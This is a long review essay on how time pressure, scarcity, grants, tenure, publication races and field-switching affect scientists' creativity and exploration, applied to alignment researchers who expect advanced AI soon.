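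None of the 14 studies concerned shortage of time, so they give no grounds for telling busy researchers that their schedule has lowered their IQ by 13 points, or at all. Overworked researchers may well think less clearly, but lack of sleep could explain that without any scarcity mindset.

### The mere urgency effect

Zhu, Yang and Hsee found in *The Mere Urgency Effect* that false urgency can also draw people to worse-paid tasks. In a version described by Government Executive (2018), people chose between two three-minute tasks, one open for 10 minutes and the other, which paid more, open for 24 hours. Some people took a $20 gift card over a $25 one, even though both deadlines left plenty of time.

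In an experiment that paid in chocolates, 31% of people chose the urgent task even though its reward was smaller, according to the Press Herald. Ercolano (2018), in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*, reports that the effect was stronger among people who saw themselves as busy and shrank when the experimenters reminded people of the payoffs as they chose. Someone deciding between a quick request and a slow project could guard against this effect by writing down what each is worth before choosing.

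No independent team seems to have published a direct replication, and in newer experiments on a related question, people made the opposite mistake. Wu (2024), in *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, had people play a game in which they ordered tasks with different deadlines and point values. People who planned the order in advance did nearly as well as possible. Those who chose tasks as they went gave too much weight to important tasks and too little to urgent ones, so they earned less. The more urgency and importance conflicted, the more people favoured importance.

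The two findings may be compatible. Wu's players could see that their aim was to collect points, and reminders of payoffs weakened the effect in Zhu and colleagues' experiments too. The deadlines in Wu's game also mattered, while those in the gift card experiment were easy to meet. People may overrate urgency in a single choice when they aren't thinking about the payoffs, and underrate it when handling many tasks with clear values. Research work is probably closer to the first case, because an email has an obvious deadline while the value of an exploratory project is vague.

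Distant deadlines can also cause problems. Ercolano describes a second set of experiments by Zhu and other colleagues, in which people judged a task to be harder when its deadline was further away, even when the two were unrelated. They committed more time and money to it, and Zhu and colleagues argue that the perceived difficulty can also lead people to procrastinate or give up. The effect was weaker for well-defined tasks and for people with experience of similar ones. Exploratory research is rarely well defined, so a researcher given five years for it might put it off because it seems daunting. An earlier deadline for a small first step could help, though the experiments did not test this.

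### Does scarcity make people more inventive?

Mehta and Zhu (2016) argued in *Creating When You Have Less* that thinking about scarcity helps creativity by putting people in a "constraint mindset". In their view, people who feel constrained look for other uses for a product, while people used to plenty use it for its normal purpose. According to the University of Illinois, they found in six experiments that scarcity led to more novel uses for products.

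*Creating When You Have Less* argues that scarcity can make people more creative, but the claim currently has little support. O'Donnell and colleagues repeated one of the paper's experiments with 319 people, and 27% of those in the scarcity condition solved the problem, compared with 29% in the abundance condition. FORRT's entry on the paper records this as a failed replication and lists no other attempts. The idea is plausible, since a laboratory that can't afford a new instrument may find an unexpected use for an old one, and the paper's other experiments could still be right.

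Even if the effect is real, it concerns scarce resources in general. Time is different because people need it to think past the obvious uses of an object. A manager who wants inventive work would do better to limit the budget or the equipment than the number of days, and even that might not work.

### What researchers short of time can expect

The most dependable finding is that people who are short of time borrow more of it. Researchers in that position can expect to postpone more work than colleagues with time to spare, and to be worse off later if the postponed work grows. They can also expect to put more effort into whatever is due next, although the blueberry players' extra care did not improve their aim.

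Whether borrowing time is a mistake depends on when it must be repaid. If saving an hour today means working two extra hours later, borrowing makes sense only when an hour today is worth more than two later ones. In the games, a point was worth the same in every round, so borrowing at that rate was usually a loss. A researcher who expects AI to take over their work in three years might reasonably save an hour now even if it adds two hours of work in year five. But that forecast is no reason to leave their code in a mess if they will need it next month.

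Scarcity theory gives much less reason to think that short AI timelines will blind people to other research directions. The best evidence for tunnelling comes from games whose results have a simpler explanation, and the experiments lasted minutes. A researcher with a three-year timeline still has thousands of working hours, and so may not be short of time in the theory's sense. If such researchers explore less, the theory alone doesn't show that they have stopped seeing the alternatives. They may have considered other directions and decided that those would take too long.

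## Diaries and surveys of people at work

Unlike laboratory experimenters, organisational researchers can follow employees through real projects for months or years. But they can rarely choose who gets which deadline, so they have a harder time telling what pressure causes. Nearly all of them measure felt time pressure by asking people how rushed they are.

### Nine thousand diary entries

The best-known of these studies, *Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002), covers 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies. Senior managers had identified the teams' projects as ones where creativity was possible and desirable. At the end of each working day, the employees rated how much time pressure they had felt, from one to seven, and how creative their work had been. They also described one event that stood out. They returned 9,134 questionnaires, 75% of the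 total.

The researchers recorded creative thinking if a person's description mentioned something like discovering, brainstorming or generating ideas, though they had not asked for stories about creativity. They also counted learning, remembering and focused concentration, so the measure is much broader than originality. Even so, only about 5% of the entries qualified.

Creative thinking became less common as felt pressure rose. On days that employees rated seven, the highest level of pressure, they were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days. If the usual rate is about 5%, that means roughly three diary entries describing creative thinking per hundred such days, instead of five. Some ideas may have gone unrecorded, because someone who has spent the day dealing with a crisis will probably write about the crisis, even if they also had a good idea.

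More pressure on one day was also followed by less creative thinking on the next two. Amabile and colleagues call this a "pressure hangover" and suggest exhaustion as one cause, but a crisis that lasted three days could produce the same pattern. They also found that the more pressure people felt in the first week of a project, the less creative thinking they showed in its first half, which lasted between three weeks and four months.

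One explanation is that some projects have too little time from the start. A software developer whom the researchers call Maria worked under a contract based on a vast underestimate of the work required. One morning she wrote the day's tasks on a flip chart, and by evening she had finished at most a fifth of them. Such a team will probably have many more days like that, whether or not each one has aftereffects.

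The employees generally believed they had been more creative on high-pressure days, but their diaries contained less creative thinking on those days. In *Beating the clock*, an interview with Melymuka, Hadley suggested that people confuse creativity with productivity, since they worked longer and listed more finished work on high-pressure days. A researcher who feels that short AI timelines have sharpened their thinking could be making the same mistake. Counting the unfamiliar ideas they have tried recently would be a better check than recalling how productive the month felt.

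### "On a mission"

Some employees did think creatively under high pressure. To learn what was different about those days, Amabile and colleagues read 100 entries from each of four kinds of day:

| Felt pressure | Days with creative thinking | Days without it |
|---|---|---|
| High | "On a mission": one main task, few interruptions and a reason for the urgency | "On a treadmill": many tasks, group meetings and changes of plan |
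| Low | "On an expedition": exploring ideas, alone or with one other person | "On autopilot": routine work with little encouragement to be creative |

People on a mission believed their work was important and could concentrate on it for much of the day. They often had to protect that time, for example by moving to a quiet room. On treadmill days, people didn't work more hours but felt even more pressed, and they rarely saw their work as important. So the same hours can feel very different depending on how often people have to switch tasks.

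The researchers' main example of a mission is the Apollo 13 flight in 1970. After an explosion damaged the spacecraft's air filtration system, engineers in Houston dropped all nonessential work and designed a replacement from materials the astronauts had on board. They had one well-defined problem and could test each design immediately, which is rarely true of a new research direction.

Amabile and colleagues describe the conditions for a mission as rare, and the evidence about missions is limited. The diaries contained only about 450 creative entries across all levels of pressure, and the account of missions comes from reading 100 of them. The researchers also counted focused concentration as creative thinking, so a day when someone simply concentrated well could count as creative, and the link between focus and creativity is partly a product of that definition.

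Alignment researchers who expect advanced AI soon may already have the urgency that a mission requires. They would still need uninterrupted days, and believing that everything is urgent could easily fill their calendars with meetings. In an interview quoted in Technoccult's *deadline pressures are bad for creativity* (2012), Amabile also doubts that most people can work this way for long without burning out. The Apollo engineers had to keep going for days, but these researchers may have to for years.

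Protecting time seems more practical than trying to create a sense of mission. Amabile and colleagues cite Leslie Perlow's research at a high-tech firm, where engineers who agreed on quiet hours got more done and felt better about their days. But the habit was hard to sustain without a deeper change in the firm's culture.

### Busy scientists at NASA

A study of working scientists suggests the opposite. *Time Pressure and Performance of Scientists and Engineers* (Andrews and Farris, 1972) reported on a NASA research division that studied how extreme conditions affect materials. Andrews and Farris surveyed 117 scientists and engineers there in 1965 and 118 five years later; 78 people took part both times. Participants estimated how much of a typical month they spent at each of five levels of pressure, from relaxed to behind on important deadlines.

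Senior colleagues then ranked the participants' work from the previous five years on innovation (new and useful lines of research), productiveness (extending established lines) and usefulness to the organisation. Andrews and Farris adjusted the rankings for experience and training.

Scientists who felt more pressure in 1965 did better over the next five years on all three measures. The correlation was 0.49 for usefulness. Those who had spent at least half their time relaxed reached the 34th percentile on average, while those who had spent half or more under great pressure reached the 74th. Usefulness did not fall at the highest levels of pressure. But only about nine people, 8% of those in the first survey, spent that much time under great or extreme pressure, so the study could easily have missed a fall.

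Andrews and Farris suggest that pressure may partly cause good performance. If successful scientists simply attracted more work, those who were useful before 1965 should have felt more pressure five years later, but the correlation was only 0.10. This makes a gradual build-up of work a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out others. For example, a manager who spotted a promising scientist in 1965 could have assigned them the urgent, important projects before they had much of a record.

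Nearly all the scientists wanted some pressure, and the high performers wanted more than the others. When people felt much more pressure than they wanted, their innovation and productiveness were low but their usefulness was not. A scientist who spends every week answering urgent requests can be valuable to a laboratory without discovering anything, so a director who judged staff only by usefulness would not notice that they were innovating and producing less.

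The NASA results and the diaries may both be right, because the diaries compare days, while Andrews and Farris compared people over five years. A busy scientist may have few ideas on the most pressured days and still achieve more than a relaxed colleague. The NASA scientists were also fairly content, with only slightly more pressure on average than they wanted. Maria's team, by contrast, would probably have welcomed the amount of pressure the NASA scientists called ideal.

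### Moderate pressure

If both too little and too much pressure harm creativity, a graph of creativity against pressure looks like an upside-down U. Andrews and Farris mention an early hint of this pattern. In 1966, Donald Pelz and Andrews found that scientists who worked nine or ten hours a day outperformed those who worked eight or eleven. People with no pressure may drift, as on the autopilot days, while people with too much have no time to develop an idea.

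*The curvilinear relation between experienced creative time pressure and creativity* (Baer and Oldham, 2006) studied 170 employees and 10 supervisors at a manufacturing organisation. The relation was an inverted U, with creativity highest at intermediate time pressure, when employees both scored high on openness to experience and had support for creativity from supervisors and coworkers. Open-minded employees may have little reason to put extra energy into new ideas if their boss dislikes new ideas, and support may do little for employees who prefer familiar methods.

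That result depends on a small group. If half the employees scored high on openness, half had strong support, and the two were unrelated, only about 43 people would have met both conditions. "Moderate" pressure was also defined by the standards of one organisation, so a manager can't use the curve to decide whether to allow two weeks or four.

How steady the pressure is may matter as well as how high it is. *Turning Daily Time Pressure into a Creative Day* (2019) argues that pressure should help highly neurotic people more than emotionally stable ones, but only when it varies little from day to day.

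### Where people look for ideas

Time pressure may also affect different kinds of creativity differently. Zhang and colleagues distinguished radical from incremental creativity. They surveyed knowledge workers at 41 Chinese organisations about time pressure, asked them 15 days later how and where they searched for knowledge, and had supervisors rate their creativity after another 15 days.

Employees who felt more pressure did less searching outside their organisation, such as asking people elsewhere how they did their jobs (a correlation of −0.26). Those who searched outside more were rated higher for radical creativity (0.28). Multiplying the two correlations gives about −0.07, so reduced outside search could explain only a small loss of radical creativity.

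Employees searched inside the organisation, for example by finding out what other departments were doing, most often when pressure was slightly above average and less often when it was lower or higher. Those who did more of this had higher ratings for incremental creativity (0.31). A moderately hurried team might therefore keep making small improvements while it runs short of unconventional ideas, and a manager who only counted suggestions would not notice the problem.

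Outside search is a form of exploration, and Zhang and colleagues use the attentional focus model to explain why hurried people drop it first. Dropping it for a busy week may be sensible, but never resuming it is probably a mistake for an employee who expects to stay in the job for years.

Pressure reduced the search for outside knowledge less among employees who made long-range plans, such as goals for a whole quarter. Perhaps planning reminded them of what the knowledge would be worth later. But people who plan that far ahead may also have jobs in which outside knowledge is more useful, so teaching others to plan might not have the same effect.

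Time pressure can both help and hinder the same person's creativity. Yu and Wang (2022), in *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, collected data three times from 342 pairs of employees and supervisors. Time pressure was linked to lower creativity through burnout, but to higher creativity through job crafting (redesigning one's own work). An overloaded employee might automate a weekly report and find a better method along the way, or might become too exhausted to try. Which path was stronger depended partly on how much employees focused on possible gains and on how their leaders managed time.

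### An average close to zero

Yuan, Wu and Xie (2024), in *The effect of time pressure on individual work outcomes*, combined 44 samples totaling 14,694 people. The average correlation between time pressure and innovative performance was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. Their analysis includes the studies by Andrews and Farris and by Baer and Oldham.

The results varied widely around that average, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the underlying correlations follow a bell curve, about 45% of them are negative. One in ten would be below −0.26 and another one in ten above 0.32. Some of the variation depended on how people worked and who judged them:

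| Samples | Number of samples | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All individuals | 44 | 0.03 | −0.04 to 0.10 |
| Team members depend little on each other | 21 | −0.10 | −0.20 to −0.003 |
| Team members depend heavily on each other | 23 | 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.21 |
| Other people rated the innovation | 14 | −0.06 | −0.17 to 0.06 |
| Employees rated their own innovation | 30 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.15 |
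| Whole teams instead of individuals | 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.37 |

An average near zero can therefore combine workplaces where pressure goes with more innovation and workplaces where it goes with less. It can also result from a curved relationship, in which creativity peaks at moderate pressure. If employees at five rising levels of pressure have creativity scores of 2, 4, 5, 4 and 2, the correlation is zero, although people at the middle level score more than twice as high as those at either end. In both cases, a manager would be wrong to conclude from the average that deadlines make no difference.

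The difference between independent and interdependent work is statistically clear, but it is surprising because people under pressure in the diary study thought more creatively when they worked alone or with one other person. Closely connected colleagues may share out urgent work and help each other when they get stuck. If so, meetings and interruptions may be what harms creativity, and a team can reduce those while still working closely together.

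The gap between self-ratings and other people's ratings was not statistically significant, but its direction was consistent with the diary findings, where people who felt pressed rated themselves as more creative than their diary entries suggested. Most of the samples relied on self-ratings, so the overall average may be slightly too favourable to pressure.

### Threat rigidity

A deadline may also affect people through what they stand to lose by missing it. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that individuals, groups and organisations all become more rigid under threat. They take in less information, and control passes to fewer people, usually at the top. Both changes push them towards the response they know best.

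Suppose a laboratory loses its largest funder. The director cancels outside seminars, starts approving every experiment personally, and assigns everyone to the method the laboratory is best known for. This may save the laboratory if the method still works, but it makes things worse if the funder left because the method had become outdated.

Staw and colleagues based the theory on a review of earlier research and collected no new data. It became popular, but according to DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, later researchers often strayed from its assumptions and did little to develop it. Researchers still need to establish which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions. The situations to consider vary widely. For example, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, discuss the theory in connection with fast-growing Australian firms, where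 the stress was often positive.

Some experiments contradict the theory, at least for individuals. In a thesis on decisions under threat, Laycock found that threatened people improved more slowly in a choice task and ended with lower scores. But they were less likely to keep repeating a choice, and they responded more to short-term rewards. In a second task, threatened people reacted more strongly to feedback and were more inclined to exploit their current beliefs.

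A threatened researcher might therefore pursue last week's most promising result instead of sticking to an old method. That would look flexible, but it would leave little time for a direction that takes a year to produce results. Laycock's experiments concern individual choices, so they don't test whether threatened organisations concentrate control at the top.

### Who gets the urgent work

Many of these findings are hard to interpret because they rely on self-reports. *The effects of perceived pressures on managerial and nonmanagerial scientists and engineers* (Beauvais, 1992) studied scientists and engineers with doctorates at a large energy laboratory. Those who felt excessive pressure also reported more strain in their roles, a worse climate at work and less satisfaction. Pressure could have caused all of this, but unhappy people may also answer every question more negatively. Zhang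 and colleagues, and Yu and Wang, reduced this problem by having supervisors rate creativity.

Diaries and surveys don't rule out reverse causation. An employee who has a good idea on Tuesday may feel rushed trying to include it in a report due on Friday, which would make pressure look helpful. A team that can't find an idea may fall behind and feel rushed, which would make pressure look harmful. Asking about pressure a month before measuring creativity only partly helps, because someone who was creative and busy last month is probably still both.

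Managers also often have good reasons to give urgent work to their best people. Andrews and Farris cite two studies from 1971 in which scientists felt more time pressure when more of their colleagues named them as helpful with technical problems. Such people may also get the most interesting projects and the best collaborators, and either could explain why they do well. They might even be succeeding despite the pressure.

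The timing of projects can also make pressure look more harmful to creative thinking than it is. In the diary study, felt pressure rose as projects approached their deadlines. Teams usually need fewer new ideas by then because they are finishing a design they have already chosen, so creative thinking could fall even if the pressure had no effect on it. A company with many similar projects could test these explanations by assigning deadlines at random and comparing the results at the same stage of each project.

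## How grants, races and job security change scientists' choices

Scientists may need years to find out whether a research direction works, far longer than most diary studies last. Economists have studied how scientists use those years by comparing people with different grants, job contracts and rivals. These conditions differ in how much time they give scientists and in what happens to those who fail, and either difference could affect exploration.

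### Paying for exploration

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, worked out how an employer should pay an employee to try an unproven method when the employer can see the results but not how the employee got them. In each of the model's two periods, the employee can use a known method, try a new one or do nothing.

In Manso's main numerical example, the known method succeeds half the time. The new one has only a 30% chance of succeeding at first, but if it succeeds once, its chance rises to 70%. An employee who does nothing still has a 25% chance of success. Suppose that working costs the employee one unit of effort per period with either method. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest pay that leads the employee to choose each method:

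| Results over the two periods | Total pay to get the known method | Total pay to get the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 8.0 | 13.3 |
| Success, then failure | 4.0 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0.7 |

An employer who wants people to use the known method pays 4 for each success. This discourages them from trying the new method, because it usually fails at first. An employer who wants exploration instead pays nothing for an early success alone, a little for an early failure and a lot for two successes.

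Under this pay scheme, an employee who fails twice earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, because the results are evidence of which method the employee used. Failing twice is more likely for someone who explores (35%) than for someone who sticks to the known method (25%), while succeeding and then failing is less likely (9% compared with 25%). The large payment for two successes stops people from doing nothing just to collect the payment for failure.

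The employer has to commit to both periods in advance, because with these numbers no series of one-period contracts would get the employee to explore. If the employer rewards early success, the employee does better with the known method, and if the employer rewards early failure, the employee does better by doing nothing. A funder who bases each year's grant on the previous year's results is offering something close to a series of one-period contracts.

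In Manso's model, the threat of dismissal can encourage or discourage exploration. It deters people from doing nothing, but it also pushes them towards the known method, which is less likely to fail early. In the lemonade-stand game, which tested Manso's theory, the threat reduced exploration. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of a commitment that frees researchers to try directions that will probably fail.

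As in the earlier break-even calculation, exploration is worthwhile only if the time horizon is long enough. With Manso's numbers, if the employee had to settle on one method after the first period, exploring would be the better choice only with five or more periods.

### Long and forgiving grants

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, supports biomedical scientists in roughly the way Manso recommends. In the 1990s it appointed them for five years at a time, let them change direction and tolerated early failure. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had shorter review cycles and defined goals, and were hard to renew if the project failed.

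In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records had looked most like those of the HHMI investigators before appointment, then compared how much each group's output changed afterwards.

By their estimates, HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any of their work from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers were newer and overlapped less with those on their earlier work, which suggests they had moved into new topics.

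The change in HHMI investigators' keywords is better evidence of exploration than their flops are. Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as a sign that the investigators took more risks, because if the institute had merely picked people who were about to become more successful, those people should have had more hits but not more flops. However, HHMI investigators published more papers of every kind. Dividing the estimates by the growth in total output gives about 41% more top papers per paper published, but slightly fewer flops.

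Selection could still explain part of the difference. HHMI's reviewers may choose investigators for ambition or unusual ideas that don't show up in a publication record, and weighting can only balance the groups on things the researchers measured.

Even if HHMI funding caused the whole difference, the extra time may not have been the reason, because HHMI grants were also larger and had fewer restrictions. A scientist with more money can hire someone to try a new technique while the rest of the lab carries on as before, and one with more freedom can drop a failing project without asking permission. Azoulay himself puts as much weight on tolerance of failure as on time. He told MIT News in 2009 that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

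### Longer grants with nothing else changed

HHMI has since extended its grants from five to seven years, arguing that stable support lets researchers take more risk. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, tested this idea by varying the length of a grant separately from its size. They asked 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities to imagine receiving an unexpected grant that they could spend on any research. Each grant was worth a random amount between $100,000 and $2 million and lasted a random number of years from two to ten. Each professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

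The table shows how many professors chose each change, and how many percentage points that share would move if the grant were twice as long or twice as large:

| Change | Share who chose it | Twice as long | Twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
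| Improve accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

After Myers and Tham corrected for multiple comparisons, only three effects were statistically significant. Both longer and larger grants made professors less interested in speed, and larger grants made them more interested in expanding ongoing projects. Longer grants did not detectably increase their interest in new directions.

Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among professors with tenure, the permanent contract that American universities award after a trial period of several years. Doubling a grant's length raised the share who chose riskier projects by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face a performance review too soon for the length of a grant to matter.

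Realistic changes to grants would have very little effect on scientists' choice of strategy. In 2015, part of the NIH introduced a grant that lasted about 30% longer than its usual ones but provided 10–20% less money. Myers and Tham estimate that receiving it instead of the usual grant would change a professor's chance of choosing a given strategy by about one percentage point.

Professors also placed little value on extra time. In a second experiment, Myers and Tham asked them how large a longer grant would have to be to be as attractive as a shorter one. On average, professors would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year, when the shorter grant averaged about $780,000. They valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time. If short grants were the main thing keeping them from better work, they should have been willing to give up more money for longer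 ones.

These results make it harder to credit the HHMI investigators' success to time alone, but the hypothetical grant was quite different from an HHMI appointment. It would have added to the funding the professors already had or expected, so their research would not have ended with it. The professors were also predicting their own behaviour with nothing at stake, and they may be poor judges of how they would use a freedom they have never had. Only about 3% of the people contacted completed the survey, although Myers and Tham found that respondents' institutions and research records resembled those of nonrespondents, which makes a badly skewed sample less likely.

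Grant length could also affect who applies. Myers and Tham found that professors differed in how much they valued time compared with money, and they think this effect on who applies probably matters more than any change in how recipients behave. A funder that introduces longer grants might therefore receive more exploratory proposals even if no scientist has become more exploratory.

### Before and after tenure

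Longer grants increased risk-taking only among tenured professors, so job security may itself encourage exploration. Tenure removes a deadline and the threat of dismissal. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American academics in 15 disciplines from five years before they received tenure to five years after.

Publication rates rose steeply before tenure and usually peaked the year before it. After tenure, they stayed high in laboratory-based fields such as biology and chemistry, but fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science. The turning point coincided with tenure rather than a particular age, since it appeared whether people received tenure six or 14 years after their doctorate.

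Tripodi and colleagues also compared these academics with people from similar doctoral programmes who had moved to Europe, joined government laboratories or not received tenure. These groups' output changed smoothly, with no comparable break. Academics therefore seem to respond to the tenure deadline, though it is hard to tell how much of the response is extra work and how much is a rush to publish nearly finished work.

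To measure exploration, Tripodi and colleagues grouped each academic's papers into topics by their shared references. About two-thirds of academics took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Almost nobody dropped all their old topics. The number of papers on old topics fell after tenure in every discipline, but in the laboratory fields, papers on new topics kept total output high.

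A topic can be new to a scientist but familiar to everyone else, so Tripodi and colleagues also counted papers that combined earlier work in unusual ways. The share of these papers rose after tenure, while the share of papers in the top 5% by citations fell. Scientists tended to publish their most novel paper after tenure and their most cited paper before it.

This pattern is consistent with job security letting people take bigger risks, but it isn't strong evidence that tenure is the cause. Unlike output, novelty showed no sharp break at tenure. Scientists might become more adventurous with experience, or run out of ideas in the topic they became known for. A real effect of tenure could also be hard to detect, because a risky study that begins the month after tenure may not be published for several years.

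The fall in highly cited papers is also ambiguous. Universities give tenure to people who have done well, and some of them were lucky, so their later papers would tend to do less well even if they kept working in the same way. New topics don't seem to explain the fall, since papers on new topics did better after tenure than papers continuing the old ones. But that comparison covers only people who published on a new topic, so it leaves out attempts that produced no paper and much of what scientists lose by moving to a new field.

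### Racing to publish first

Scientists with secure jobs may still hurry because another laboratory could publish first, which in effect gives them a deadline whose date they don't know. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied the effects of such rivalry in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Structural biologists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores every structure on objective measures of quality. One measure is resolution, the finest detail the experiment could detect.

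Hill and Stein used the database's timestamps to identify races, in which teams worked on identical structures at the same time. They also estimated how important each project would have looked before it started by predicting the structure's citations from facts already available to researchers, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of this ranking with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be part of a race. Researchers finished them more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, so researchers had taken the least care over the structures that mattered most to other scientists.

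Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain why the structures of important proteins were worse. Controlling for it barely changed the results, and Hill and Stein also made a better comparison, with federally funded groups whose job was to determine a wide variety of structures. These groups cared less about publishing first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams' structures. If difficulty were the explanation, the quality of these groups' structures should have dropped as much for important proteins as other teams' did, but it dropped less.

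Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks when they believed competition was strong. This supports the view that rivalry causes the hurry, and suggests that believing in a rival is enough. If four percentage points is a 60% increase, only about one in ten structures was part of a recorded race even among the promising ones, so many of the teams that hurried may have had no rival close behind them.

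A team that hurries may be acting sensibly, because the team that publishes second gets less credit. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost the race were less likely to publish in top journals and received 21% fewer citations. But these teams still kept most of the reward, so a scientist who thinks that coming second is worth nothing will cut more corners than the penalty justifies.

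Rushed work also costs science as a whole money. Other teams eventually redid many of the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, and a typical one costs about $120,000 to replicate. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take longer. But other scientists got a usable structure two months earlier, which could be worth the extra cost when the need is urgent.

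### More time or less fear of failure

HHMI funding and tenure both give scientists more time and make failure less dangerous, so we can't tell from either which matters more. Myers and Tham changed only the time allowed by an imaginary grant and found that professors became less hurried but hardly more exploratory. In the lemonade-stand game, changes in pay alone had large effects on exploration. These results suggest that extra time does little for exploration if scientists still expect to be punished for failing. This conclusion is tentative because it compares what professors said about an imaginary grant with what players did in a short game.

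Competition seems to have a clearer effect on how carefully scientists work than on how much they explore. Hill and Stein show that researchers do competitive projects faster and less well, but we can't tell from their results which projects people avoid because of competition. Some scientists may choose an obscure problem because nobody else is working on it, in which case competition would increase exploration. Others may join a race because they see many people working on a problem and conclude that it is important.

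An untenured professor who avoids a risky project and a biologist who skips a quality check may both be responding calmly to the rewards they face. If so, a funder or university would have to change those rewards to change the behavior. The studies barely measured how rushed scientists felt, so feeling rushed may have made both behaviors more likely without researchers noticing.

Funders of alignment research can tolerate failure even if they expect advanced AI soon. A funder who expects it in three years could still promise a researcher two years of support whatever the first year's results. Myers and Tham's evidence suggests that this promise would have the most effect on researchers whose jobs are already secure. Others might also need to know they will have a job after the grant ends.

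A funder could separate the effect of more time from the effect of a lenient review by randomly giving scientists short or long grants, each with either a strict or a lenient review. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment on grant design too expensive to run themselves, since the median grant at the universities they studied was worth $300,000 and lasted three years. With 100 scientists in each of the four groups, grants of that size would cost $120 million. But a large agency already spends that much on grants, so its main added costs would be the longer grants and tracking the results.

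## Changing direction in an emergency: crash programmes and the cost of switching

Money and job security can free scientists to change direction, but they don't give them skill in the new subject. That matters most in an emergency such as a war or a pandemic, when many people start working on a problem they have never studied and have little time to learn. The move is exploration for each scientist, who can't be sure of doing well, but it may be the opposite for science as a whole if everyone moves to the same few problems.

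### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far scientists and inventors moved from their earlier work and how well the new work did. The team includes Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who also studied races in structural biology. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited in the previous three years:

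pivot = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Here x lists how often the new paper cites each journal, and y does the same for the earlier papers. The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if there is no overlap. If an author used to cite two journals equally often and now cites one of them and a third journal equally often, the pivot is 0.5. For patents, the researchers used technology categories instead of journals.

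A paper counted as high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of the most distant ones. Patents also had less impact the further they were from their inventors' earlier work. This penalty for changing direction has grown over the past five decades and appears across fields, career stages and types of funding.

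People who change subject may already have been doing badly, so the move may not have caused their weaker results. To check this, Hill and colleagues looked at scientists who had been building on someone else's work when it was retracted. These scientists had an outside reason to move, and their results were also weaker when they did.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version questioned the measure's use of journals instead of fields and thought the benefits of pivoting were under-explored. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. If newcomers' papers take longer to attract readers, an early citation count will make them look worse than they are.

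The pandemic drew scientists into a new subject all at once, and those who wrote about COVID-19 moved unusually far from their earlier work. Their papers were highly cited on average, as one would expect given worldwide interest in the topic, but scientists who had moved further still tended to have less impact with their COVID-19 papers. An epidemiologist's paper would therefore tend to do better than a physicist's, even if the physicist's did better than most papers in physics.

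People who change subject at the start of their careers also tend to do worse. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to doctoral programmes, of whom 15% were admitted. The average change of discipline was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for grades and background. Among those who enrolled, it was associated with a 10.7% lower graduation rate at any given time. The study found no reliable evidence that those who got through made up for this with unusually influential papers.

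### Whether to switch anyway

Judging by the figures for papers, a scientist who makes the largest kind of move to a new topic cuts their chance of a high-impact result to less than a third of what it was. The move could still be right if a good result on the new topic were four times as valuable as one on the old topic, as was plausibly true of a vaccine in 2020. Citations are a poor measure of this value because they mostly reflect what other academics found useful.

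The value of switching also depends on how much the newcomer adds to what others would have done without them. The hundredth person to build a model of the epidemic probably adds very little, however urgent the epidemic is.

Whether a researcher should switch to an urgent problem depends on how much time is left. Suppose they produce one unit of results a year in their own field. If they switch, they produce a third of a unit a year for two years while they learn, and then one unit a year, but each unit is worth twice as much. Over N years, staying is worth N and switching is worth 2N − 8/3, so switching is better only if N is more than about 32 months. With five years left, switching is worth 7.3 and staying is worth 5. With two years left, switching is worth 1.3 and staying is worth 2.

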